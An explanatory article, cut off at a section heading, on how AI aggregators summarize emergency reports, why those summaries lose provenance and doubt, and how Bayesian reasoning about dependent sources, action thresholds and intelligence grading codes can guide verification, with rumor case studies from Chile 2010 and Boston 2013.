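# Verifying AI summaries of an emergency when the sources are unreliable

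## How AI systems build a picture of an emergency

In emergency management, an AI aggregator is software that gathers reports from many sources and combines them into one written or mapped account of what is happening. Its inputs can include social media posts, emergency calls, news stories, sensor readings and satellite images. Its output may be a short alert, a damage map, or a long report on the day's casualties and needs. Officials and aid workers use these accounts to decide where to send crews, which roads to close and whom to evacuate. They usually have to decide while many of the reports are still unconfirmed, and some of those reports turn out to be wrong.

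### Situational awareness

These people want situational awareness, which means knowing what is happening in an emergency, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Much of the early research on it concerned fighter pilots. Endsley and Jones (1997), in *Situation Awareness Information Dominance & Information Warfare*, a report for the US Air Force, divide situational awareness into three levels. Perception is noticing the relevant things and their state, such as a river gauge reading four metres and debris piling up against a bridge during a flood. Comprehension is putting those facts together in the light of one's goals, such as recognising that the bridge carries the only road to the hospital. A novice may perceive as much as an expert and still fail at comprehension. Projection is foreseeing the near future, for instance that water will cover the road within two hours.

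Endsley and Jones argue that awareness exists only in a person's mind. A technical system detects only part of a situation and displays only part of what it detects, and the person takes in only part of the display. They also cite a study of fire commanders by the psychologist Gary Klein, who found that these experts rarely compared options. The commanders classified the situation and then recalled a response from memory. If people decide this way under pressure, a wrong picture of the emergency leads almost directly to a wrong action, with little deliberation to catch the error. Endsley and Jones also note that small changes in how sure people are can greatly change their conclusions. A summary that omits its sources' doubts therefore does more damage than its wording suggests.

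In American local government, the people who need this awareness work in an emergency operations centre. The *Emergency Operations Center How-to Quick Reference Guide* (2022), from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), describes it as a physical or virtual place from which leaders coordinate information and resources to support the crews at the scene. Analysts there condense data from many sources into reports for decision makers. Other staff track requests for equipment and people, or plan for the coming days, and senior officials set policy. In the standard American command structure, a team called the Situation Unit maintains the picture. The training course *Planning Section Chief* (2012) lists questions the unit should answer, including what happened, where things stand now and how far the incident could grow, which are close to Endsley's three levels. The *Emergency Operations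 Center Management and Operations Student Manual* (2012), however, defines situational awareness as identifying, processing and comprehending critical information, and leaves out projection.

The centre's main written product is the situation report, a dated, attributed document that states needs, actions, gaps and key figures for the people running a response. FEMA's glossary defines it as "Confirmed or verified information regarding the details of an incident." By that definition, a text that a machine writes from unconfirmed posts is not a situation report, even if it looks like one.

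### Crisis informatics and the systems now in use

Crisis informatics, the academic field that studies this, combines computing with social science. *Engage and Mobilize!* (Purohit, Buntain and colleagues, 2025) traces the field to a 2007 paper by Leysia Palen and Sophia Liu, who foresaw, without mentioning social media, that information technology would encourage the public to improvise in a crisis. Early research used Twitter to improve situational awareness, and hundreds of papers have since proposed ways to filter, rank, map or summarize posts. Practice has changed less than researchers hoped. Purohit and colleagues surveyed about 150 emergency professionals in the United States and Europe and interviewed 11 of them. Local agencies valued social media highly for situational awareness, but staff still struggled to deal with incomplete posts, locate events and judge the motives of the people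 posting. The survey ran from March to September 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so it describes problems that already existed when language models came into wide use.

People commonly compile situation reports by hand within the first 24 hours of an emergency and update them daily, according to LT4CPR's *Shared Task*, a research competition on language technology for crises. The 2026 competition asked teams to generate these reports automatically from social media messages and their metadata.

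Commercial alerting services did this earlier. Dataminr, which sells alerts to police forces and other customers, advertises that it processes more than a million public data sources in real time. Customers choose which places, topics and event types to receive alerts about, and an AI feature summarizes fast-moving events in a "Live Brief". Security Informed (2025) relayed the company's October 2025 announcement of AI agents that autonomously choose where to look and assess whether what they find is relevant.

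Aid organisations have built their own tools. Paris Peace Forum's project page *GANNET* (2025) describes a platform by the organisation Data Friendly Space that reports on security, displacement and economic conditions during crises. The page lists a deployment for Sudan and another in development for the Middle East. GANNET SituationHub's weekly *Sudan Crisis Situation Analysis* (2026) for 5 to 11 January 2026 draws on thousands of humanitarian sources, according to its makers. It appeared on ReliefWeb, the United Nations' site for humanitarian reports. The aid organisation iMMAP has an "AI Situation Room", which Pizzini, Rukundo and Chataigner (2026) presented in *From Data to Decisions* at a geoscience conference in May 2026.

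Anyone with a phone can also ask a public chatbot whether a road is open or a rumor is true. People working in the response use general-purpose AI too, often for writing. *Responsible GenAI Use During Active Armed Conflict* (2026) describes volunteers in Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms, local mutual-aid groups, who use it to prepare English documents for their funders. Some worried that such a report could misrepresent conditions on the ground. If an aggregator then uses a distorted report as a source, it passes on the distortion under an aid group's name.

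### One post, from collection to report

*Extracting Disaster Impacts and Impact Related Locations in Social Media Posts* (Hameed, Ranathunga and colleagues, 2025) quotes a post written after an earthquake in Mirpur, in Pakistan-administered Kashmir: "Jatlaan canal embankment is damaged." The writer added that the canal starts at the Mangla dam and irrigates Punjab.

The post contains a claim, which is one checkable statement about the emergency, with a place and a time. While it circulates unconfirmed, the claim is also a rumor, which in this field may prove true or false. The claim also has a provenance, which is the record of who first made it, when, where and how it reached the reader. Most of the information lost in the steps below is provenance.

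To collect posts, a program first requests them from a platform, typically by keyword, and receives whatever the platform's rules allow. Erokhin and Komendantova, in *Social media data for disaster risk management and research*, list the resulting gaps: some groups of people hardly use the platform, a few hyperactive users post far more than everyone else, and a change in access rules can cut off or skew the sample. An English keyword search would also miss an Urdu post about the same canal. Collection can lose details of the posts too. HumAID, a widely used research collection of about 77,000 English tweets selected from some 24 million, holds tweet identifiers and text, so Kumar (2026), in *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, had to work out the day each tweet was written from its identifier number.

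Filtering separates posts about the emergency from everything else. The canal post passes easily. A neighbour's reply, "are you sure? I drove past at noon", may be filtered out because it contains no word for damage, and the only recorded doubt about the claim would be lost. Software also misreads slang and irony. A filter that looks for the expected pattern can miss an unusual report, which may be the one that matters.

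Next the system classifies what remains under headings such as casualties, requests for help or damage to infrastructure. The label records the type of information but can lose the content. Hameed and colleagues give the example of a post about wildfires near Athens that reported 211 houses destroyed, 234 badly damaged and at least 80 people dead. An established scheme files the post under infrastructure and utility damage, so anyone looking for deaths would miss it. Research tests also long overlooked content. Buntain, introducing a set of tests called CrisisFACTS, noted that its predecessor, which ran from 2018 to 2021, scored systems on the type of information in a tweet but ignored what the tweet reported.

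Locating damage is hard because a post may also name places that were not hit. The canal post names five places: the canal, the dam, Punjab, Mirpur and the surrounding territory. Hameed and colleagues read it as reporting damage only to the canal and Mirpur. A program that placed the damage at the Mangla dam would make a broken canal bank look like a possible dam failure. The writer's profile does not help much, because the town it lists may not be where the writer was. Hameed and colleagues trained a language model to pick out only the places that had been hit. It reached an F1 score of 0.74, on a scale from 0 to 1 that falls both when a system misses places and when it adds wrong ones. That was far better than the untrained model, but the trained model still missed or wrongly added many places.

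Suppose thirty more posts mention the embankment. The system merges them into one item to spare the reader, which can hide whether thirty people each saw the damage or twenty-nine copied one person's post. How much further reports corroborate a claim depends on whether they are independent, meaning that their errors have no common origin. Merging can also hide a claim's age. If the system keeps the time of the newest copy, a claim from the morning appears to date from the afternoon. For the 2023 edition of CrisisFACTS, Buntain, Horne and colleagues (2023) added ratings for both problems, so that an extracted fact could be rated as redundant or as "lagged", meaning out of date.

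A language model then writes the summary, and this is the step most likely to lose the doubt that sources expressed. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) asked three AI tools questions about 300 news, legal and academic documents. The tools seldom invented names or numbers, but they did turn one person's opinion into a general fact, an error the researchers call attribution drift. Similarly, *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that shortening transcripts of Japanese medical videos mostly removes conversational hedges, the spoken equivalents of "I think" and "maybe". Neither study concerned emergencies, but eyewitnesses hedge in the same way. Summaries can also contradict their sources about time. *Where did you get that?* (2025) examined AI summaries of crisis posts and found six cases in which a summary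 sentence contradicted the source attached to it, most of them due to a shift in time.

In the last step, the system arranges the summaries under the headings of a situation report. This layout suggests that somebody has vouched for the contents, but the document often lacks the details that would support that impression. Kumar's AI drafts included their date, issuing organisation and update number less often than professional reports did. By this point, the claim about the embankment may appear under "Infrastructure" as a plain statement that doesn't mention a witness, a time or the neighbour who had driven past at noon.

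### How sources fail

Even a system that lost no information during processing would still depend on the quality of its sources. Sources can fail in at least six ways, and official sources can fail in all six. The examples below are invented and use the same canal.

| The report is | From the public | From an official source |
|---|---|---|
| False | A resident mistakes rainwater for a breach | A ministry declares the canal intact before anyone has inspected it |
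| Outdated | A warning about a blocked road circulates after crews have cleared it | The road authority's map still shows last night's closures |
| Wrongly located | A real photo of damage carries the name of the next town | A gauge registered under old coordinates puts its reading on another canal |
| Copied | Forty accounts repeat one sentence without naming its writer | Three agencies each publish one field office's death toll as their own |
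| Fabricated | Someone invents a trapped family to gain followers | A government at war makes up an account of the damage |
| Silent | Nobody posts from the worst-hit village because its phone mast is down | A gauge loses power, and its last normal reading stays on the screen |

Mistaken and fabricated reports need different handling, because an honest witness will usually correct a mistake when asked, while a fabricator will add detail. Missing reports are the easiest problem to overlook, since an empty area on the map looks the same whether nothing happened there or nobody could call. *The New Disaster Frontier* (Erokhin and Landicho, 2025) describes how "information vacuums", the periods of high uncertainty just after a disaster, quickly fill with a mix of facts, fears and fabrications. After major earthquakes, for instance, online talk often turns to the theory that HAARP, an American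 research programme, is used as a weather weapon, and bot-like accounts are disproportionately active in spreading conspiracy stories.

Official sources have failed in real emergencies. After the Myanmar earthquake of March 2025, the GANNET platform automatically took in media that people later identified as government propaganda, according to a 2026 article in Alternatives Humanitaires co-written by a researcher who had worked on AI at Data Friendly Space. *The State of Open Humanitarian Data 2026* (2026), from the Centre for Humanitarian Data at OCHA, the UN's humanitarian coordination office, estimates that 68 percent of crisis data across 22 humanitarian operations was available and up to date, down from 74 percent a year earlier. Another 21 percent was out of date and 11 percent was unavailable. A lack of funding explains some of the gaps. In Sudan, the UN's migration agency had to cancel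 the contracts of more than 100 data collectors, which disrupted its displacement figures until emergency funding arrived, according to the centre's *Changes to Data Availability on HDX in 2025*. *Causal Evidence Extraction and Triangulation in Crisis Reports using Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the reports on ReliefWeb reflect uneven geographic coverage, the incentives of the organisations that write them, and the languages they write in.

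A ministry still deserves more trust than an anonymous account. But an aggregator that trusts a source just because it is official will repeat that source's errors and make them seem more credible.

### Three questions about one sentence

Suppose a commander reads on a screen that the earthquake has damaged the Jatlaan canal embankment. The commander needs to know whether the sentence is faithful to its sources, meaning that somebody in the collected posts claimed this about this place and time, with this much certainty. The commander also needs to know whether those sources are right and whether the claim is certain enough to act on.

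The answers can differ in any combination. A summary that faithfully reports a mistaken post is wrong, and one that drops the witness's "I think" is unfaithful even if the embankment has broken. A one-in-five chance of a breach could easily justify sending a car to look, but moving hospital patients on the same evidence might do more harm than good. The action threshold is the probability above which acting on a claim leads to better results on average than not acting. It depends on how serious each mistake would be, so summarizing more carefully will not determine it.

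Many current tools help mainly with faithfulness. In Hagar and colleagues' test, NotebookLM, a Google tool that attaches citations to its answers, made unsupported statements in 13 percent of its responses, compared with 40 percent for ChatGPT and Gemini. The sample was small and the models date from mid-2025, so the exact rates matter little now. But a citation only leads the reader back to the post and doesn't show whether its writer had seen the canal.

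Some researchers try to assess the sources themselves by plausibility, meaning how well a claim fits what is already known or expected. Douglas, Delos Reyes and Kitamoto (2026), in *LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis reporting*, object that most automated pipelines treat every claim as equally plausible once they have classified it. They took more than 200,000 posts about six earthquakes and gave a language model each post together with the US Geological Survey's estimate of the impact at that location. The model returned a plausibility score from 1 to 5 and a separate figure from 0 to 100 for its confidence in that score. The plausibility score is a sensible way to decide which posts to look at first, but a poor way to decide which are true, because a report of a real collapse in a district that shook only lightly would score low and a rumor invented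 to match the estimate would score high. Douglas and colleagues partly acknowledge this problem. They do not treat the estimate as ground truth, and they accept that a correct local report may diverge from it.

Verifying a source's claim means checking it against evidence that does not depend on the original report, such as a patrol at the canal, a gauge downstream, or a caller who has not seen the post. GANNET's Sudan analysis advertises "human-in-the-loop verification", but that phrase could describe an analyst who compares the text with its sources or one who telephones somebody in Sudan. A logistics officer about to send trucks needs to know which check was done.

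## What several uncertain reports are worth in theory

Checking a claim takes time, so whether to check before acting depends on how likely the claim already is to be true and how much harm each possible mistake would do. Probability theory is one way to work this out. In an invented example, an earthquake strikes at night and a resident posts that the town's road bridge has collapsed.

### One post, five witnesses, five copies

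Suppose that engineers, before seeing any post, would give such a bridge a 5 percent chance of collapsing in an earthquake of this size. Statisticians call this the prior probability. As odds, it is 1 to 19. Suppose too that a resident would post about a collapse with probability 0.4 if it had happened and, through error or malice, with probability 0.1 if it had not. The post is then four times as likely if the collapse is real, and that ratio of 4 is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest in odds:

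odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

One post from the resident changes the odds that the bridge has fallen from 1:19 to 4:19, a probability of about 17 percent. In a thousand such earthquakes, the bridge would fall in 50, and the resident would report it in 20 of those. It would stand in the other 950, and the resident would wrongly report a collapse in 95 of those. Only 20 of the 115 posts would be true, even though the resident is a fairly good witness.

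Each further independent report multiplies the odds by 4. Two reports bring the probability to 46 percent, three to 77, four to 93 and five to 98. Five copies of one post leave it at 17 percent, because people who repeat a post would do so whether or not the bridge was standing. Records of past disasters show that real copying is less simple, because people choose what to pass on. Still, if a screen shows only "5 reports", the probability could be 17 percent or 98 percent, depending on whether the reports are copies or independent.

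### Reports that are partly copies

Usually some posts are copies and nobody knows which. Suppose that each of four later posters is equally likely to have looked at the bridge or to have repeated the first post without looking. Those who look post with the same probabilities as the first resident. A later post then appears with probability 0.7 if the bridge has fallen (0.5 from copying, plus half of 0.4) and 0.55 if it has not (0.5 plus half of 0.1). The likelihood ratio of each later post drops from 4 to about 1.3, and with all five posts the probability of a collapse is only 36 percent.

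An even chance of copying therefore removes much more than half of a post's value. Tracing the posts can restore some of it. If an analyst establishes that two of the four later writers saw the bridge and the other two copied, the probability rises to 77 percent. If the analyst finds that all four copied, it falls back to 17 percent. In both cases the probability changes because the analyst has learned where the posts came from, without any new report about the bridge.

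Copying is one of several forms of dependence. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, distinguish sources that use the same evidence, sources that confer before reporting, and sources with a common background, such as two doctors who trained together. In their example, a storm has a prior probability of 50 percent, and two friends each pass on, not always faithfully, a forecast that is right 80 percent of the time. The first friend's report of a storm raises the probability to 68 percent. The second friend's raises it to 82 percent if the friends heard separate forecasts, but to 76 percent if they heard the same one.

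In the shared case, the second friend still makes it more certain that the forecast predicted a storm. But no number of friends repeating that forecast could raise the probability of a storm above 80 percent, the forecast's own accuracy. Similarly, ten news sites quoting one police officer can make it nearly certain that the officer said the bridge was down, but not that the officer was right. Experiments that Pilditch and colleagues cite suggest that untrained people overlook this redundancy when sources share evidence, and do better when sources share a background.

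Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, express a set of dependent numerical estimates, such as three agencies' figures for the depth of floodwater, as an equivalent, smaller number of independent ones. If the errors of J equally good estimates all have the same correlation r with one another, their average is as precise as that of J / (1 + (J − 1)r) independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.5, five estimates are worth 1.7 independent ones, and no number of estimates is worth more than two. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* concludes that consulting many experts is often not worthwhile. In an emergency, a different kind of evidence, such as a photograph of the flood against a building of known height, would usually help more than a sixth agency using the same gauge.

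Reports are harder to weigh when the reader sees only what an intermediary passes on. Pilditch and colleagues add a third person, Danny, who hears both friends and gives the reader one answer. In their example, Danny says "storm" 70 percent of the time when both friends do, half the time when they disagree and 30 percent of the time when neither does. His answer carries the same weight whether the friends heard one forecast or two. They attribute this to Danny following the same rule in both cases, which seems too strong, because if his rule in both cases were to speak up only when both friends agreed, the figures would again be 76 and 82 percent. They are still right that a reader must know Danny's rule to calculate what his answer is worth.

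An AI aggregator is in Danny's position. A reader can't calculate how much weight to give "Multiple reports indicate that the bridge has collapsed" without knowing how the system counts reports and whether it removes copies first. How language models treat repetition in practice has to be tested.

### Witnesses of unknown reliability

The calculations so far took the quality of each witness as known, but a duty officer usually knows nothing about the people posting. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed a model in which the reader learns about the event and the witness at the same time. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, set out its assumptions. A witness is either perfectly reliable or a "randomizer", whose statements have no connection with the truth. Let h be the prior probability of a collapse, r the probability that the witness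 is reliable, and a the probability that a randomizer announces a collapse. After one report of a collapse:

probability of collapse = h(r + (1 − r)a) / [h(r + (1 − r)a) + (1 − h)(1 − r)a]

probability that the witness is reliable = hr / [hr + (1 − r)a]

Let h be 0.05, r be 0.6 and a be 0.5, a coin toss. The first formula gives a 17 percent chance that the collapse is real, as before, because these values also make the report four times as likely if the collapse is real as if it is not. The second formula gives 13 percent for trust in the witness, down from 60, because the witness reported something improbable. If a second independent witness of the same kind agrees, trust in the first rises to 34 percent, and after five agreeing reports it reaches 74 percent.

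People reason roughly this way. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, gave participants a series of reports and asked how reliable each source seemed. Ratings fell after one report of something unlikely and rose as other sources agreed. They fell again when participants learned that the sources might share a background, such as a school with a poor reputation. If an aggregator that scores accounts marks down the first person to report a surprising disaster and never revises the score, it will discount that person's next report as well.

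The model also gives a reason to value unusual details. *Testimony* (2003), a chapter of Bovens and Hartmann's book *Bayesian Epistemology*, discusses how a report that initially seems less plausible can earn more confidence than a more plausible one when several independent witnesses give it. If exactly one bridge in a region is down, each witness might be 60 percent likely to be reliable and otherwise name a bridge at random. In a region with two bridges, the bridge one witness names is 80 percent likely to be the fallen one, rising to 94 percent if a second witness agrees. In a region with a hundred bridges, the probability is only about 60 percent with one witness but 99.6 percent with two who agree, because two people guessing at random would hardly ever name the same bridge. In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, Bovens and Hartmann likewise tie the benefit of consistent reports to sources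 that are independent and partially reliable. Copied reports are perfectly consistent but not independent, so an unusual detail in the same words in two posts is better evidence of copying than of a collapse.

The model has limits that matter in a crisis. Merdes and colleagues point out that its basic version cannot represent a source that lies consistently. The philosopher Erik Olsson's rival model can, but a reader who starts with the wrong expectations may mistake an honest source for a liar. Merdes and colleagues argue that neither model solves the basic problem of establishing trust from testimony alone.

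Pilditch and colleagues recount Bovens and Hartmann's finding that repeated readings from one device are sometimes worth more than readings from two, because consistent results suggest that the device is not producing noise. This reasoning assumes that a faulty device gives random values. A river gauge stuck at its last reading would also give consistent results, so consistency would not show that it was working.

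### When a probability is high enough

Whether 17 percent is enough depends on the action. Let C be the cost of acting when the claim is false, and L the net loss from failing to act when it is true, meaning the harm that acting would have prevented, less what acting would have cost. If the claim has probability p, acting has an expected loss of (1 − p)C from false alarms, and not acting has an expected loss of pL from missed emergencies. Acting is better when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which is to say when

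p > C / (C + L)

A commander should act on a claim when its probability exceeds the action threshold, C/(C + L), where C is the harm from acting on a false claim and L is the harm from failing to act on a true one. Closing a bridge to traffic forces some drivers to take a detour, while leaving a collapsed bridge open could kill people. If L is 50 times C, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2 percent. Sending the town's only rescue crew to the bridge leaves everyone else without help, so C is larger. If L is only twice C, the threshold is 33 percent. If the reported collapse has a 17 percent chance of being real, the commander should close the bridge and keep the crew where it is.

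Labeling the claim with a term such as "verified" or "unverified" would hide this difference. Staff required to act only on verified reports would leave the bridge open, while requiring them to act on every credible report would make them send away the crew.

With these numbers, the commander should have closed the bridge before anyone posted, since the prior of 5 percent is already above the threshold. Deciding when to reopen it is harder, because closing a bridge does relatively little harm and so requires less corroboration than reopening it. Suppose that independent witnesses now report that the bridge is intact, and that each report is four times as likely if the bridge is intact as if it has collapsed. The first report lowers the probability of a collapse from 17 percent to 5, which is still too high. The second lowers it to 1.3 percent, and the commander can reopen the bridge.

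### What a check is worth

Suppose someone could check the bridge and report its condition without error before the crew leaves. Without the check, the commander's best choice is to keep the crew back, at an expected loss of 0.17 × 2C, or about 0.35C. With it, the crew goes only if the bridge is down, and the expected loss is zero. The check is therefore worth up to about 0.35C, less the effort it takes and the harm caused by the delay. If the delay would remove half the benefit of sending the crew to a real collapse, the check's value falls to about 0.17C.

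The value of a check depends on how much doubt remains about the decision. At the threshold of 33 percent, a perfect check would be worth 0.67C. Once five independent witnesses have raised the probability to 98 percent, it would be worth less than 0.02C, and the crew should go without checking.

Real checks are sometimes wrong. Suppose the dispatcher can phone a shopkeeper near the bridge who is right four times in five, whether or not it has collapsed. If the shopkeeper confirms the collapse, its probability rises to 46 percent and the crew should leave. If the shopkeeper denies it, the probability falls to 5 percent and the crew should stay. The call is worth about 0.11C for this decision, roughly a third of the value of a perfect check. It is worth nothing for deciding whether to close the bridge, because either answer leaves the probability above the 2 percent threshold for closing it.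 It therefore makes sense to close the bridge before checking, but to check before diverting the crew.

Another copy of the original post doesn't help with either decision. An aggregator that responds to a request for confirmation by retrieving more posts with the same origin takes time without reducing the risk.

### What silence can mean

The absence of reports can also be evidence. Suppose a district has a 30 percent chance of serious damage, and then nobody there posts or calls for an hour. Because damage can bring down phone masts, a damaged district might have an 80 percent chance of being silent and an intact one a 40 percent chance. Silence is then twice as likely if the district is damaged, so the odds of damage double from 3:7 to 6:7, and the probability rises to about 46 percent.

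If the phones are working, silence could instead make damage less likely. If a damaged district would stay silent with probability 0.2 and an intact one with probability 0.4, silence lowers the probability of damage to about 18 percent. In a district where few people post on any day, the two probabilities may be almost equal, and silence is then very weak evidence. So before an aggregator's map shows a quiet district as unaffected, somebody should check whether the phone network there is working and how much traffic is normal at that hour. Silence from two villages that depend on the same mast also doesn't count as two independent warnings.

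The commander could act on a list of silent places, with the time of the last message from each. At 46 percent, a drone flight over the silent district could well be more useful than a second flight over a street that thirty people have already filmed.

### The Admiralty code

During the Second World War, the British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed a two-part grade for intelligence reports that NATO still uses (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025, *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments of information*). A letter from A to F rates the source, mainly on its past record. A number from 1 to 6 rates the information, mainly on whether other sources confirm it and whether it fits what is known. The grader is supposed to choose the two independently, so an unlikely claim can get a poor rating even if it comes from a good source. "Probably true"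 information from a "fairly reliable" source gets C2.

Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, tested what the grades meant to 37 US Army captains who were about to finish an intelligence course. The captains gave the probability that a report was true when they knew only its letter or only its number. Their average answers were:

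| Grade of source | Average probability | Grade of information | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 86% | 1: confirmed by other sources | 93% |
| B: usually reliable | 73% | 2: probably true | 79% |
| C: fairly reliable | 57% | 3: possibly true | 61% |
| D: not usually reliable | 36% | 4: doubtfully true | 38% |
| E: unreliable | 18% | 5: improbable | 21% |
| F: cannot be judged | not asked | 6: cannot be judged | not asked |

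Individual captains differed widely, even though the averages look orderly. Their answers ran from 40 to 80 percent for "possibly true" and from about 15 to about 65 percent for "doubtfully true". With a threshold of 33 percent for diverting the rescue crew, some captains would have sent it on a "doubtfully true" report and others would not. When Samet asked about combined grades, the captains mostly agreed on which were better but not on how likely a report with a given grade was to be true. The gap between the highest and lowest answers averaged about 45 percentage points. Samet had also excluded 12 participants for incoherent answers, so disagreement among all the participants may well have been greater.

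Only 10 of the 37 treated the letter and number as independent, as the army manual required. Samet cites a similar pattern in an army exercise that Baker, McKendry and Mace studied in the 1960s, in which B2 made up 74 percent of all ratings. Daniel Irwin and David Mandel, who study intelligence methods, suggested in 2019 that B2 is a comfortable grade to give because it lets raters recommend the information without sounding overconfident. If most reports carry the same grade, it does little to help a reader choose between them.

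Later experiments tested whether analysts give the same answer twice. Mandel, Irwin and two colleagues reported in 2023 that analysts were less consistent when the letter and number clashed, as in A5 or E1. Kelly and colleagues repeated the work with 74 Canadian and British analysts and 175 non-analysts. They used a different measure of error because they suspected the earlier one made middling judgments look less consistent than extreme ones. With the new measure, errors were smallest for moderate clashes such as A3, both in their own data and in the 2023 data, so it is unclear whether clashing grades cause the inconsistency. Analysts and non-analysts behaved much alike, though only 62 percent of the analysts were familiar with the scales.

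For emergencies, the grade "confirmed by other sources" is the weakest part of the code. Samet asked what should happen when a few sources confirm each other's highly improbable story. If forty accounts repeat one post, a grader who doesn't check where they got it could give it the top number. Samet proposed replacing both grades with a single probability of truth that takes the source's record into account. That would remove some ambiguity, but it would hide whether the doubt comes from a poor source or an unlikely claim, which call for different checks. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) proposes a formal procedure for sorting messages into descriptive categories. Kelly and colleagues would like such replacements tested against the code, including a nine-cell table that combines an honest, imprecise or dishonest source with true, indeterminate or false content.

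### Acting without exact numbers

A duty officer is unlikely to know these probabilities during an emergency, and a figure such as 17 percent suggests more precision than the inputs have. But the decision often depends only on the rough size of the probabilities. Suppose the officer knows only that the prior is between 1 and 20 percent and that a post is between 2 and 10 times as likely if the collapse is real as if it is not. After one post, the probability of a collapse is between just under 2 percent and 71 percent. Even the lowest value just reaches the threshold for closing the bridge, so the officer can close it without more precise estimates.

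The same range does not settle whether to send the crew, because 33 percent falls well inside it. The objection holds for this decision, and better arithmetic will not change that. But the officer can still use the calculation to see which decision needs a phone call first.

The harms of the two mistakes are also easier to weigh than they look, because only their ratio matters. The officer can ask how many needless closures the town would accept to avoid leaving one collapsed bridge open. The answer need not be as high as 50. If the probability of collapse is 17 percent, closing the bridge is right for anyone who would accept at least five. People may still disagree about the crew, because both choices put lives at risk, and the person in command should set those priorities openly. If an aggregator ranks or suppresses claims by a fixed confidence score, part of that decision is already built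 in and not shown.

Misjudging whether reports are independent can cause a larger error than misjudging how reliable a witness is. If each post is only twice as likely to appear when the collapse is real as when it isn't, five independent posts still give a probability of 63 percent, instead of 98. If the five are copies, the probability is 17 percent or less. Even a rough judgment of dependence is therefore useful. Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000), in *Assessing dependence*, compared six ways of getting such judgments from people and found that simply asking experts for a correlation was a reasonable approach. Their methods were meant for experts helping to build a model, who have more time than a dispatcher, but a dispatcher can at least ask each caller whether they saw the collapse themselves.

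Rough numbers are least reliable when somebody is trying to deceive the system. On an ordinary day, the chance that the bridge has collapsed might be one in a thousand, and one post with a likelihood ratio of 4 would leave it far below the threshold for closure. Three posts that seem independent would raise it to 6 percent, enough to close the road. A hoaxer with three accounts could achieve the same result, because the ratio of 4 was based on ordinary witnesses and does not apply to someone trying to get the road closed. Requiring more posts does not help, since the hoaxer can write as many as needed, so the report has to be checked against a source the hoaxer does not control, such as a traffic camera or a patrol.

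## What records of posts show about rumors and corrections

The bridge example made assumptions about how often people post false claims, copy one another and object when a claim is wrong. Researchers have tried to measure these habits by saving posts from past emergencies and sorting them by hand. Most of the large studies used Twitter posts from 2010 to 2017, before the site became X, so their percentages describe the users and rules of that time. The studies also disagree about whether a crowd of users corrects its own mistakes, which matters to anyone building an aggregator.

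### Chile, 2010

A magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck off the coast of Chile before dawn on 27 February 2010, and a tsunami followed within minutes. In *Predicting information credibility in time-sensitive social media*, Castillo, Mendoza and Poblete describe a collection of 4.7 million tweets from that day and the next three. They took every tweet from Santiago's time zone, plus others containing words such as the names of affected towns. They picked seven claims that proved true and seven that proved false, each with close to a thousand tweets or more. For each claim, they set aside identical retweets and sorted the rest by whether they affirmed, denied or questioned it.

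About 95 percent of the tweets about the true claims affirmed them, and almost none denied them. About half of the tweets about the false claims denied them, and 30 percent affirmed them. Later researchers often cite this result to support the idea that crowds correct themselves.

One rumor, a false tsunami warning for Valparaíso, accounts for much of the average because it drew 605 of the 836 denials. Among the tweets that affirmed, denied or questioned the other six false claims, 26 percent were denials and 52 percent were affirmations. A false report of looting in parts of Santiago drew 218 affirmations and two denials, similar to the 149 affirmations and no denials for a true report of looting in Concepción.

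Users also reported a real tsunami in the coastal towns of Iloca and Duao, but the authorities at first ignored it. Of 153 distinct tweets about the tsunami, 140 affirmed it and none denied it. An aggregator that waited for official confirmation would have left out one of the most destructive parts of the disaster.

### Boston, 2013

On 15 April 2013, two bombs near the finish line of the Boston Marathon killed three people and injured more than 260. *Rumors, False Flags, and Digital Vigilantes* examines three false rumors in 10.6 million tweets that Starbird, Maddock and colleagues collected over the following six days. Unlike the Chilean team, they counted every retweet.

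| False rumor | Tweets spreading it | Tweets correcting it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| An eight-year-old girl died while running the race | 90,668 | 2,046 | 44 to 1 |
| US special forces or security contractors carried out the attack | 3,793 | 212 | 18 to 1 |
| The missing student Sunil Tripathi was one of the bombers | 22,819 | 4,485 | 5 to 1 |

The largest rumor grew out of a true report by NBC News that an eight-year-old spectator had died. About 45 minutes later, a Twitter user described the victim, who was a boy, as a girl who had been running the marathon. Within minutes, someone else added a photograph of a girl in a race.

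Sunil Tripathi was a 22-year-old student at Brown University who had been missing since 16 March. His family was looking for him through social media and the press, so his name and face were already public when the FBI released grainy pictures of two suspects shortly after 5 pm on 18 April. Around 7:40 pm, a former schoolmate tweeted that Tripathi resembled one of the suspects, and Reddit users took up the comparison. Until 2 am, only one to three tweets a minute mentioned the rumor, and most of them were speculative.

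At 2:43 am, on the night of the police shootout with the real suspects, a user wrote that Boston police had identified Tripathi. Seven minutes later another user falsely wrote that the name had come from the police scanner. Between 2:40 and 3:00, false tweets rose from 40 to 4,690 per ten minutes, and some established news outlets passed the claim on.

In *Characterizing Online Rumoring Behavior Using Multi-Dimensional Signatures*, Maddock, Starbird and colleagues tracked corrections of the false claim that Tripathi was a bombing suspect. By 3:20 am, one user had pointed out that the scanner had never named him. The volume of corrections came close to that of false tweets at 5:21, as people quoted an NBC statement that he was not a suspect. It overtook the volume of false tweets at 6:48, as news spread that the suspects were Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev. The search for Tripathi ended on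 23 April when his body was found, and he had died weeks before the bombing.

Someone reading a summary at 3 am would have seen thousands of posts that seemed to be based on police information and almost none that disputed them. In this case the people posting corrected the error, but it took them about four hours. The quickest check was to ask who had actually heard the name on the scanner.

### Why the two studies disagree

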